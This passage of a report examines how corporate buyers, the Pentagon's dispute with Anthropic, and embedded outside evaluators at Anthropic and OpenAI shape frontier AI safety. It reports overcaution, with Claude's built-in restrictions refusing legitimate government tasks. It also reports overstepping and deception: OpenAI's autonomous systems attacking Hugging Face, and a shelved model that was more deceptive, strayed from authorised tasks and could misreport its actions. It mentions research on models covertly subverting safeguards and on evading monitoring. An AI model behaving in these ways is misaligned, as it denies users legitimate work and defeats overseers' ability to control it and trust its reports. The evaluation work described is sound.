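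JPMorgan requires suppliers to notify it only of incidents that affect the bank's services or data. If a developer's model escaped from a test and reached a third party's server, the developer would not have to tell the bank unless the bank's own services or data were affected. A buyer concerned about frontier safety would need a clause covering any serious incident with the model, regardless of who was harmed.

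JPMorgan's furthest-reaching rule requires a vendor to ensure that its subcontractors also meet the bank's minimum requirements. A developer that supplies the vendor's model could well count as a subcontractor, so on paper the bank can impose conditions on a developer with which it has no contract. But those conditions cover matters such as encryption, passwords and backups. JPMorgan does require "red teaming", but it uses the term for simulated attacks on the supplier's staff and computer systems, so a developer could satisfy the rule without testing whether its model helps people build weapons.

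Audit rights would let the bank check the vendor for itself. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required EU banks' technology contracts for critical or important functions to include rights of access, inspection and audit. The act is meant to keep banks running safely, so an auditor would look at the security and continuity of the service. Tests for biological weapons risks would be hard to justify as part of such an audit.

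The liability cap is the contract term that involves the most money. Under OpenAI's standard cap of twelve months' fees, a bank that paid $5 million a year and lost $40 million to a faulty model could recover at most $5 million. With a negotiated cap of $50 million, OpenAI might have to pay the whole $40 million, which would give it a good reason to prevent that kind of fault. But the higher cap would protect only the bank, and wouldn't increase what OpenAI owed to people outside the contract after a catastrophe.

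It is hard to establish how often large buyers win such terms, because they seldom publish their AI contracts. JPMorgan's rules are its opening position and do not show what OpenAI or Anthropic has accepted. In their 2023 guidance, American regulators expected that some suppliers would have too much bargaining power for a single bank to get the terms it wanted. They advised a bank in that position to determine whether it could accept the remaining risk, and suggested that it might look for another supplier or negotiate jointly with other customers.

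Buyers can't easily find another vendor when three developers supply over 80% of the market. Negotiating together seems more promising. Banks have already agreed on a set of questions through FS-ISAC, and they could in principle agree on minimum acceptable answers. They have not published any such minimum.

### What the EU's code of practice adds

European law entitles some companies to information they would otherwise have to negotiate for. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their documentation duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

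A company that builds a product on a signatory's model is entitled to standard information about it, including the model's version and release date, its intended and prohibited uses, the inputs and outputs it can handle, what the company needs to connect it to other software, and the type and origin of the training data. The company can request more information if necessary to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for its own product, or to comply with the Act. The developer should normally reply within 14 days.

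That second right goes somewhat beyond the high-level file that Punzi and colleagues describe, although developers can still protect trade secrets. It is also tied to the company's own product. A vendor of loan software could reasonably ask how well the model handles long financial documents, but would struggle to justify asking whether it can help design a virus.

The code covers such dangers in a separate chapter on safety and security. Developers of the most capable models must assess catastrophic risks and report on them to the EU's AI Office. They publish a summary only when this is needed to assess or reduce the risks, so a customer has no general right to read the full report.

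A bank that builds its own agent on Claude counts as a company building on the model and can send Anthropic questions under the code. If the bank buys a finished agent, the vendor has that right instead, and the bank has to rely on its contract with the vendor.

### The developers' certificates

Developers do not want to answer hundreds of questions separately for every customer, and a certificate lets them answer many at once. The most visible certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) describes the standard as a set of requirements for establishing, running and continually improving an AI management system.

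The organisation has to decide who is responsible for AI, assess risks and possible effects on people, choose safeguards, keep records, audit itself and fix any problems it finds. An accredited auditor then checks whether it does these things.

The standard does not require a particular test score, largely because it has to work for any organisation that develops or uses AI. A hospital with a scan-reading tool, a bank with a chatbot and a frontier model developer can all apply for the same certificate, and no single score would make sense for all three. So each organisation sets its own goals and decides how much risk it will accept, and the auditor checks whether the organisation follows its own process.

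One developer might refuse to release a model that gives useful help with weapons in 1% of attempts, while another might set the limit at 20%. Both could be certified if they had assessed the risk, justified the decision and kept to it. A bank would learn from the certificates that each company had a process for deciding, but not that one company's limit was far more permissive.

Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, describing it as independent confirmation of how it governs AI and an addition to its existing safety policies. It did not cite a customer's request in that explanation. The Cloud Security Alliance's public registry has listed the certification since 21 October 2025.

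The registry lets buyers look up suppliers, and its AI programme has several levels. A company reaches the first by submitting its own answers to the questionnaire. For the second, the Cloud Security Alliance requires ISO/IEC 42001 certification and a questionnaire that has passed an automated scoring system. The system scores the written answers and does not test the model.

According to Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don't Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026), Anthropic, Microsoft, and the customer-service software companies Sierra and Zendesk had made submissions to the registry. Microsoft and Zendesk had reached the full second grade, so Microsoft holds the ISO certificate as well. A hurried buyer could misread Anthropic's entry because the registry lists its ISO certificate under a general "Level 2" heading for third-party audits.

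OpenAI's older entry, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for OpenAI* (2024), contains only the general cloud questionnaire, which covers the OpenAI API and the business and education versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI may still hold an ISO certificate, since a company can have one without adding it to this registry.

Developers find the certificate useful because earning it involves much of the work needed to answer the alliance's questionnaire. Bregkou compared ISO/IEC 42001 with the alliance's 247 controls and found that the standard fully covers 145, partly covers 97 and does not cover five.

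The certificates are probably developers' clearest response to corporate buyers in general. Annual audits may well lead a developer to keep more orderly records, which help when something goes wrong. But no developer has reported that certification led it to add a test for dangerous capabilities or to hold back a model.

### A planned set of controls for catastrophic risks

The Cloud Security Alliance accepts that its controls leave gaps in covering catastrophic risks. Its *Catastrophic Risk Annex* (April 2026) announced an extension that would identify which existing controls matter most for these risks, add new ones and specify what evidence an independent assessor should demand.

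The examples are more concrete than most of the existing questionnaire. Assessors would try to bypass the requirement for human approval. They would also check that the off switch still works under pressure, that operators can return the system to an earlier state, and that the model resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat its safeguards). Most of these examples concern loss of control, but the alliance has brought in national security specialists, so the final version may cover weapons in more detail.

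Buyers cannot use any of this yet. Work began in June 2026, and the CSAI Foundation's *Catastrophic Risk Annex* page gives a target completion date of December 2027. The foundation is a nonprofit that the alliance set up for its AI work. Under the April plan, assessors would try out the controls on AI developers, other companies and cloud providers in the first half of 2027. In August the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) repeated that it would run these pilot audits with real organisations, but did not name any.

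The project's founding benefactor is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. If banks had been pressing hard for such controls, one might expect them to have paid for the work, as American insurers pay for crash tests. Buyers could still adopt the finished controls, whoever paid for them. If, from 2028, a group of large banks bought models only from developers that had passed an outside check against the controls, they would be making a direct commercial demand for frontier safety.

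### What buyers worry about and what they buy

In surveys, many business leaders say they have slowed their use of AI for fear of errors, and the Geneva Association, whose funders sell AI insurance, found wide interest in it. Neither result shows how much performance a company would give up, or how much more it would pay, for a model with better protection against catastrophic misuse.

However, Trout and colleagues report that business spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025. Companies could still have been holding back, since one that quadrupled its spending may have planned to spend even more. But developers whose sales are growing this fast will not feel much pressure from customers who say they are being careful.

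They also report that models' reliability (their consistency, robustness and predictability) has improved more slowly than their capabilities. This may be because buyers have paid for capability and put up with the mistakes. It may instead be because reliability is harder to achieve, in which case even strong pressure from customers would not have closed the gap quickly.

The way companies buy AI tools probably limits the weight they give to safety. In the ACLU's process, a staff member first explains why they want the tool, and the review follows. FS-ISAC's workbook also starts from a planned use. Vendors either pass or fail this kind of review. If three pass, the bank is likely to choose among them on performance and price, and the vendor with the best safety record gains nothing from exceeding the requirements.

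A lost sale would be much stronger evidence than any survey. Buyers do act when their own data is in danger. Opet wrote that JPMorgan had isolated some compromised suppliers after incidents over the previous three years, and he urged other companies to reject insecure ways of connecting software. The bank was concerned that attackers could get in through a supplier.

There is no publicly documented case of a bank or other large company rejecting or leaving a developer because of poor frontier safety. Such a decision could stay private, since a bank has little reason to announce which vendors it turned down or why. The public complaints, such as those about Fable 5's safeguards and data retention, are mostly about too much caution.

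## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept a contract term or face penalties, and Anthropic refused. Companies rarely publish what they demand of AI developers, but in this case the demand, the threat and the answer are all public. However, a government is a very different buyer from a bank, and the Department wanted fewer restrictions, whereas people who hope for buyer pressure usually assume that customers will ask for more.

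### What the Department asked for

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, at first through the software company Palantir. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic's usage policy for these customers was looser than its public one but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

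That autumn the two sides began negotiating over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's platform for giving its staff access to AI models. The Department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed, except for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general policy. In a strategy memo published by the Department of War (2026), he told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days, so Anthropic's competitors would face the same term.

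Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on the 27th. If Anthropic refused, the Department would label it a supply chain risk, a legal category for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Hegseth also suggested the Department might make Anthropic supply Claude without the two limits under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence.

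### The reasons on each side

The day before the deadline, Amodei (2026) gave a separate reason for each of Anthropic's two exceptions in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He argued that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger both soldiers and civilians. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said the Department had not taken up his offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

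Amodei's objection to mass surveillance would hold even if Claude worked perfectly. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to stay within the law did not reassure him, because the law allowed much of what he feared.

The Department said it could not let a private company dictate how it uses its tools in a national security emergency, S&P Global reports. The democratic argument for this position is that voters can replace a government and Congress can tighten the surveillance laws, but neither has any say in Anthropic's terms. The practical argument is that a commander under attack may not have time to call Anthropic for an exception to its limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, told a court that Anthropic's leaders said at a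 December 2025 meeting that the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic denied wanting any part in operational decisions and said it had proposed contract wording that ruled this out.

The two sides also disagreed about what had already happened. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation and that, to his knowledge, the exceptions had not held back the armed forces' use of Claude. Michael said an Anthropic executive had talked to one of the Department's software suppliers and questioned the use of Claude in an operation. A federal appeals court later found that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. That finding does not necessarily contradict Amodei, because a model trained to refuse certain requests may also refuse legitimate ones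 that look similar, without anyone at Anthropic stepping in.

Amodei called two of the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. The Department could answer that the more it depends on a product, the more it has to worry about whether the product will work.

### The penalties and the two court rulings

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Department six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not cooperate during the phase-out. Soon afterwards Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

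The formal notices reached Anthropic on 4 March. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon announced the next day that the designation was "effective immediately". Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington because the Department had relied on two statutes, and only the appeals court in Washington can review actions under one of them.

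| Measure | What it covered | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | All use by federal agencies | Blocked in San Francisco |
| Hegseth's announcement | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Blocked in San Francisco |
| Designation under a 2011 procurement law | Sensitive military systems, including contractors' work on them | Blocked in San Francisco |
| Exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | The Department's information systems, including contractors' work on them | Upheld in Washington |

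In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first three measures on 26 March. The Pentagon's chief technology officer replied that the ban still stood (Breaking Defense, *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands*, 2026). Lin's final ruling on 27 August permanently blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026), which Anthropic had never disputed.

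Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The Department's own memo justifying the designation had helped Anthropic's case. In it, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in a "hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers had also conceded in March that Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic had no legal effect.

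The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, ruled the other way on 25 September by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and the two sides had recently disagreed over whether the contract allowed its use in an ongoing military operation, so the Department could not be sure Claude would do what it needed. Katsas also held that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

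The wording of the statutes may explain part of the difference. The law before Lin concerns sabotage by "an adversary", a term that is hard to apply to an American company arguing openly over a contract. The law before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person", which easily includes such a company. The wording does not explain why the courts also read the government's motives differently.

The technology trade association CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the second ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Developers have some reason to worry. Katsas's first example of a restriction built into Claude was its refusal to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. He did not call that refusal a risk, and the Department had not complained about it. But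 a developer that sells to the Department may now wonder which other refusals a future secretary would object to.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. Morse based the forecast on only three cases, all major pro-executive rulings that the court had reversed since 2018.

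A win for Anthropic would not oblige the Department to buy Claude again. Curi (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban in early September despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

### What the competitors accepted

The Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI within hours of Trump's order. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says that OpenAI later described the deal as confusing. The Pentagon has since signed agreements with eight companies to use their AI on its classified networks: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection. Its announcement, reposted by garymarklevin in *AI AND THE DOD*, says the technology will be for "lawful operational use" on those networks.

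That phrase is close to the one Anthropic rejected, but it does not show whether all eight gave up every limit, because a developer could sign such a contract and still train its model to refuse some requests. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

Because competitors were willing to sell, the Department had much less to lose from Anthropic's refusal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude is worth $300 million a year to the Department and the next best model is worth $270 million. If every developer insisted on Anthropic's two limits, the Department would lose $300 million a year by rejecting them. If one competitor accepts the Department's terms, the loss falls to $30 million a year plus the cost of switching. Hegseth made a similar point at the February meeting, when he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said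 the Department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

Switching took time. In June the Department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The move was still unfinished on 11 September, about ten days after the original 180 days ran out, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

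Anthropic's refusal therefore kept Claude out of uses the company considered unsafe or wrong, but it could not keep other companies' AI out of them. Developers would have had more power if they had all insisted on the same limits, though competitors that agree on terms of sale may break antitrust law. A buyer who wants more safety has the opposite problem, because if one bank demands extra tests and the others do not, the developer can sell to the others.

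### How other customers reacted

Several federal agencies dropped Anthropic within days. The Treasury ended all use of Claude, the General Services Administration removed it from the government's shared AI platform, and the State Department told staff it would comply with Trump's order. The agencies were following an order, so their decisions are weak evidence of what they thought of the two limits.

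Private customers became nervous too. Anthropic told Lin's court that more than 100 business customers had asked about the designation, that deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars had stalled, and that some customers had ended their contracts. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic had to show serious harm to win the injunction, so it had reason to present the worst cases. The customers it described mostly feared losing government business or being drawn into the dispute. No large company is known to have moved its business to Anthropic because of the refusal, or to have left OpenAI or Google over their military contracts.

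The contract was small for Anthropic. It was worth $200 million over two years, and $100 million a year is little more than one day of the company's average revenue in the first half of 2026. The penalties put far more money at risk. Anthropic had expected several hundred million dollars from the public sector in 2026, and it argued that the ban could cost it billions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). Its revenue kept growing, but Lin had suspended the broadest penalties within a month, so the growth does not show that Anthropic could have withstood all of them.

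Amodei also says that Anthropic earlier gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A developer with many other customers can evidently afford to lose a large one, but a start-up that depended on the Pentagon for half its sales would have found it much harder to refuse.

### Limits on use and tests of the model

Anthropic tries to prevent misuse of Claude by training the model to refuse some requests, running separate safeguards that detect and stop harmful activity, and requiring customers to accept a usage policy. The negotiations were about the usage policy. The Department did not ask Anthropic to drop a test for dangerous capabilities or to release a model sooner, and Anthropic did not offer any new tests when it refused. Tests were relevant only as evidence for Anthropic's judgment that Claude was not ready for autonomous weapons.

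The two limits would also have been hard to enforce. The Department runs Claude on classified networks cut off from the internet, and Anthropic says it cannot see, change or switch off the model there. If an analyst used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably never find out. The company would have to trust the Department to keep its word and hope that Claude's training led it to refuse. The same isolation weakens the Department's claim that Anthropic might sabotage the model remotely. In March the government's lawyer said he knew of no evidence that Anthropic could alter the model without the Department's consent, though an audit of the question was under way.

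Hegseth's January memo does discuss testing, though those passages played little part in the dispute. He listed "test and evaluation" among the "blockers" that slow the use of AI, and wrote that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". He also wanted the Pentagon to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers.

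These passages mainly affect the Department's own checks. The 30 days start at release, so a developer can still test a model for as long as it likes beforehand. But the Department then has at most a month to find faults the developer missed, and a supplier that asks for longer may lose the contract.

In June the same government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 because there was a way around the model's safeguards. As a customer, the government had wanted fewer limits on its own use of Claude, but as a regulator, a role private buyers don't have, it wanted stronger protection against what other people might do.

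### Powers that no private buyer has

A private company could copy part of the Pentagon's response. It could end its contract with Anthropic and forbid its suppliers to use Claude when working for it, much as JPMorgan already extends its security rules to subcontractors.

A private company could not order the Treasury to cancel a subscription, threaten Anthropic with prosecution, use a national security law to label it a risk, or use the Defense Production Act to force a sale. Even the government had less power than Hegseth claimed. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) told customers that the risk designation could affect only work on the Department's contracts, and government lawyers later took much the same position in court.

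The First Amendment, on which Lin relied, bars the government from punishing a company for its speech, but it does not bind private customers. A bank that disliked Amodei's public statements could cancel its contract for that reason alone, if the terms allowed cancellation.

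## Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026

The Pentagon pressed Anthropic to loosen its terms and failed. Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI accepted more outside scrutiny, letting evaluators work inside their offices with access to models and records the public cannot see. The developers did change their testing in this case, but it is hard to determine who or what caused the change.

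Outsiders had already tested frontier models, but usually just before release. OpenAI has let independent evaluators try early versions of its models since GPT-4. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, thinks testing just before release is too late. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked a company that hosts AI models for others. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

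### What the evaluators can see

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, were getting "employee-like access" to the company. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), reports that their access to internal tools is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face.

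OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four evaluators. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

| Developer | Evaluator | Main subject | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Safety practices, incidents and the alignment of models, including during training | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly subvert their developers' safeguards | Publishing what employees say requires OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
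| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | The first phase covers only that run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | No published results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside a model as it trains | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

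Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine four of OpenAI's claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind it. METR has more freedom within its assigned training run, where it can set its own priorities and design experiments.

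Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will have six weeks from early December to assess a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this "is not comparable to" employee-level access. Transluce may ask for more access, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's answers.

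Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised something closer to Anthropic's arrangement. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantial conversation. That would probably discourage an engineer worried about management from contacting Apollo. OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

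### What they can publish

Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its conclusions, but it can remove evidence for them. OpenAI's evaluators face similar redactions. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

The rule on conversations is stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a safety monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds the gap itself, for example in the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that refusal limits the conclusions.

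The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models could hide more from the public. Much of the danger that led to these programmes comes from models in development, where the Hugging Face incident began. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will see only those about released models.

The evaluators' independence also varies. METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI accept computing power from the developers but not payment. OpenAI must approve the individual Transluce staff. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

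Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, credits METR with professionalism and candour but argues that it is too small, and too close socially to Anthropic's staff, to hold the company to account. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, on grounds that are hard to answer. A bank supervisor works for the government and can order changes, whereas METR can publish a warning and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access.

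### METR's first reports from inside Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, and held about fifteen interviews. If AI helps to build its successor, a developer may have less time to find a dangerous ability before the next model arrives.

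METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the document expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Only someone with inside access could have pointed out how close the figure was to two.

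METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. METR was still able to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

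Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that gave Anthropic more formal control, including the right to veto the whole review and redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal risk report and so had seen far fewer secrets. Greater access later let METR learn more, but it also gave Anthropic more to redact.

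### Dating the causes

Several possible causes fall within a few months of each other, and the order rules some of them out.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic submits a confidential draft for its share offering |
| 12 August | METR begins its assessment at Anthropic |
| Up to 12 September | Amodei pledges employee-like access for outside evaluators, and Altman follows |
| 22 September | OpenAI publishes principles for outside safety assessors |
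| 28 September | Reuters reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | Developers sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces METR's access |
| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its share offering document |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces its four evaluators |
| 3 December | The White House announces a 31 December deadline for hiring outside auditors |

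The accord is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump. Anthropic describes one commitment as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

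METR had begun working at Anthropic seven weeks before the signing, so the accord did not start that work. Both programmes were in place before the deadline became public. The accord may still have made the pledges harder to abandon. A promise to this government mattered to Anthropic, which had lost sales of Claude Fable 5 for weeks because of a government order in June.

The case that the accord prompted the agreements is stronger at OpenAI, which presented them as a way of meeting the commitment. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's more demanding pledge in doing so. The accord's looser wording might have lowered the standard, since a company can truthfully call a six-week project a partnership with an outside evaluator. A better test of the government's influence will be whether Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX hire auditors by the deadline, especially any that had shown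 no earlier interest.

State and European laws probably explain part of the general trend. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and was designed to satisfy California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. Those rules give developers a reason to document their tests and, in some cases in Europe, to involve outside evaluators. They do not explain why Anthropic gave METR desks and company computers, which goes well beyond a written framework.

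State attorneys general also have leverage over OpenAI through commitments they obtained when it restructured, which cover safety decisions and the nonprofit's control over them. Not For Private Gain (2026), which criticizes the restructuring, argues that the nonprofit is accountable for OpenAI's handling of a dangerous incident, including how quickly the company resumed training and testing the same models. This may help explain why Transluce's full findings go to a committee of the nonprofit's board.

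Anthropic's share offering is a possible motive for using outside evaluators, and the timing fits, but there is little direct evidence for it. A company about to sell shares has a reason to look well governed, and an outside evaluator can make its safety claims more believable. But METR's reports suggested that Anthropic had been too reassuring, and they appeared two weeks before its shares began trading. If Anthropic had cared only about the offering, it could have waited.

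Public alarm better explains OpenAI's timing. According to NPR, Altman made his pledge after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the field and Anthropic had promised a similar programme. OpenAI would have looked less careful than its main rival if it had promised nothing. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors ten days after the pledge and a week before the accord.

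The developers were also extending earlier work. METR lists a review of an Anthropic risk report from October 2025 and a three-week attempt in early 2026 to get around the company's monitoring of its own AI agents. The attempt found several new weaknesses. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models but decided which private information it could disclose.

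Amodei explained in September why Anthropic wanted embedded evaluators. He wanted AI companies to slow the development of the most powerful models, and he called the evaluators the key step for verifying that companies were keeping a promise to do so. A developer will be more willing to slow down if it can tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Anthropic therefore has a reason to want evaluators at OpenAI as well as in its own offices, even if no customer has asked for them.

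No buyer or insurer is known to have asked for either programme. Anthropic writes that it wants to be "publicly accountable" for its decisions but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or competitors. Transluce does not mention customers or insurers in its account of its terms. Accenture advises many large companies on technology, so its involvement might reflect interest from business customers, but this is a guess.

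Most likely, Anthropic's leaders wanted the evaluators for their own reasons and already had a working relationship with METR. OpenAI then probably responded to Anthropic's pledge and to the alarm over its own incident, with the accord influencing what it eventually delivered. A private request from a large customer could have contributed without leaving evidence, but the known causes explain the dates well enough without one.

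### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. This is much stronger evidence of a safety decision than a new evaluation programme. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer and users intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

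Reliability and frontier safety overlap here, so a buyer would care about both faults. If the travel company's refund agent ran on such a model, it might issue unapproved refunds and then misreport them. OpenAI may therefore have expected customers to complain, and fear of losing them could have influenced its standards.

Even so, the reported reason was OpenAI's own tests. Nobody has described a bank threatening to cancel a contract or an insurer threatening to withdraw cover, and buyers could hardly have threatened this over a model they had not seen. The report came a day before the accord was signed, so OpenAI might also have wanted to avoid trouble with the government, though this is speculation.

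Competition evidently did not prevent the delay. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Outsiders still cannot tell how far GPT-6.1 fell short, or whether OpenAI would have made the same choice if the model's successor had been a year away.

### AVERI's proposal for regular audits

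The new programmes will last only as long as each developer is willing to continue them. AVERI, an institute that works on independent audits of AI developers, wants a more permanent arrangement. Its best-known proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author, Miles Brundage, works there. The paper describes auditors who would check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards.

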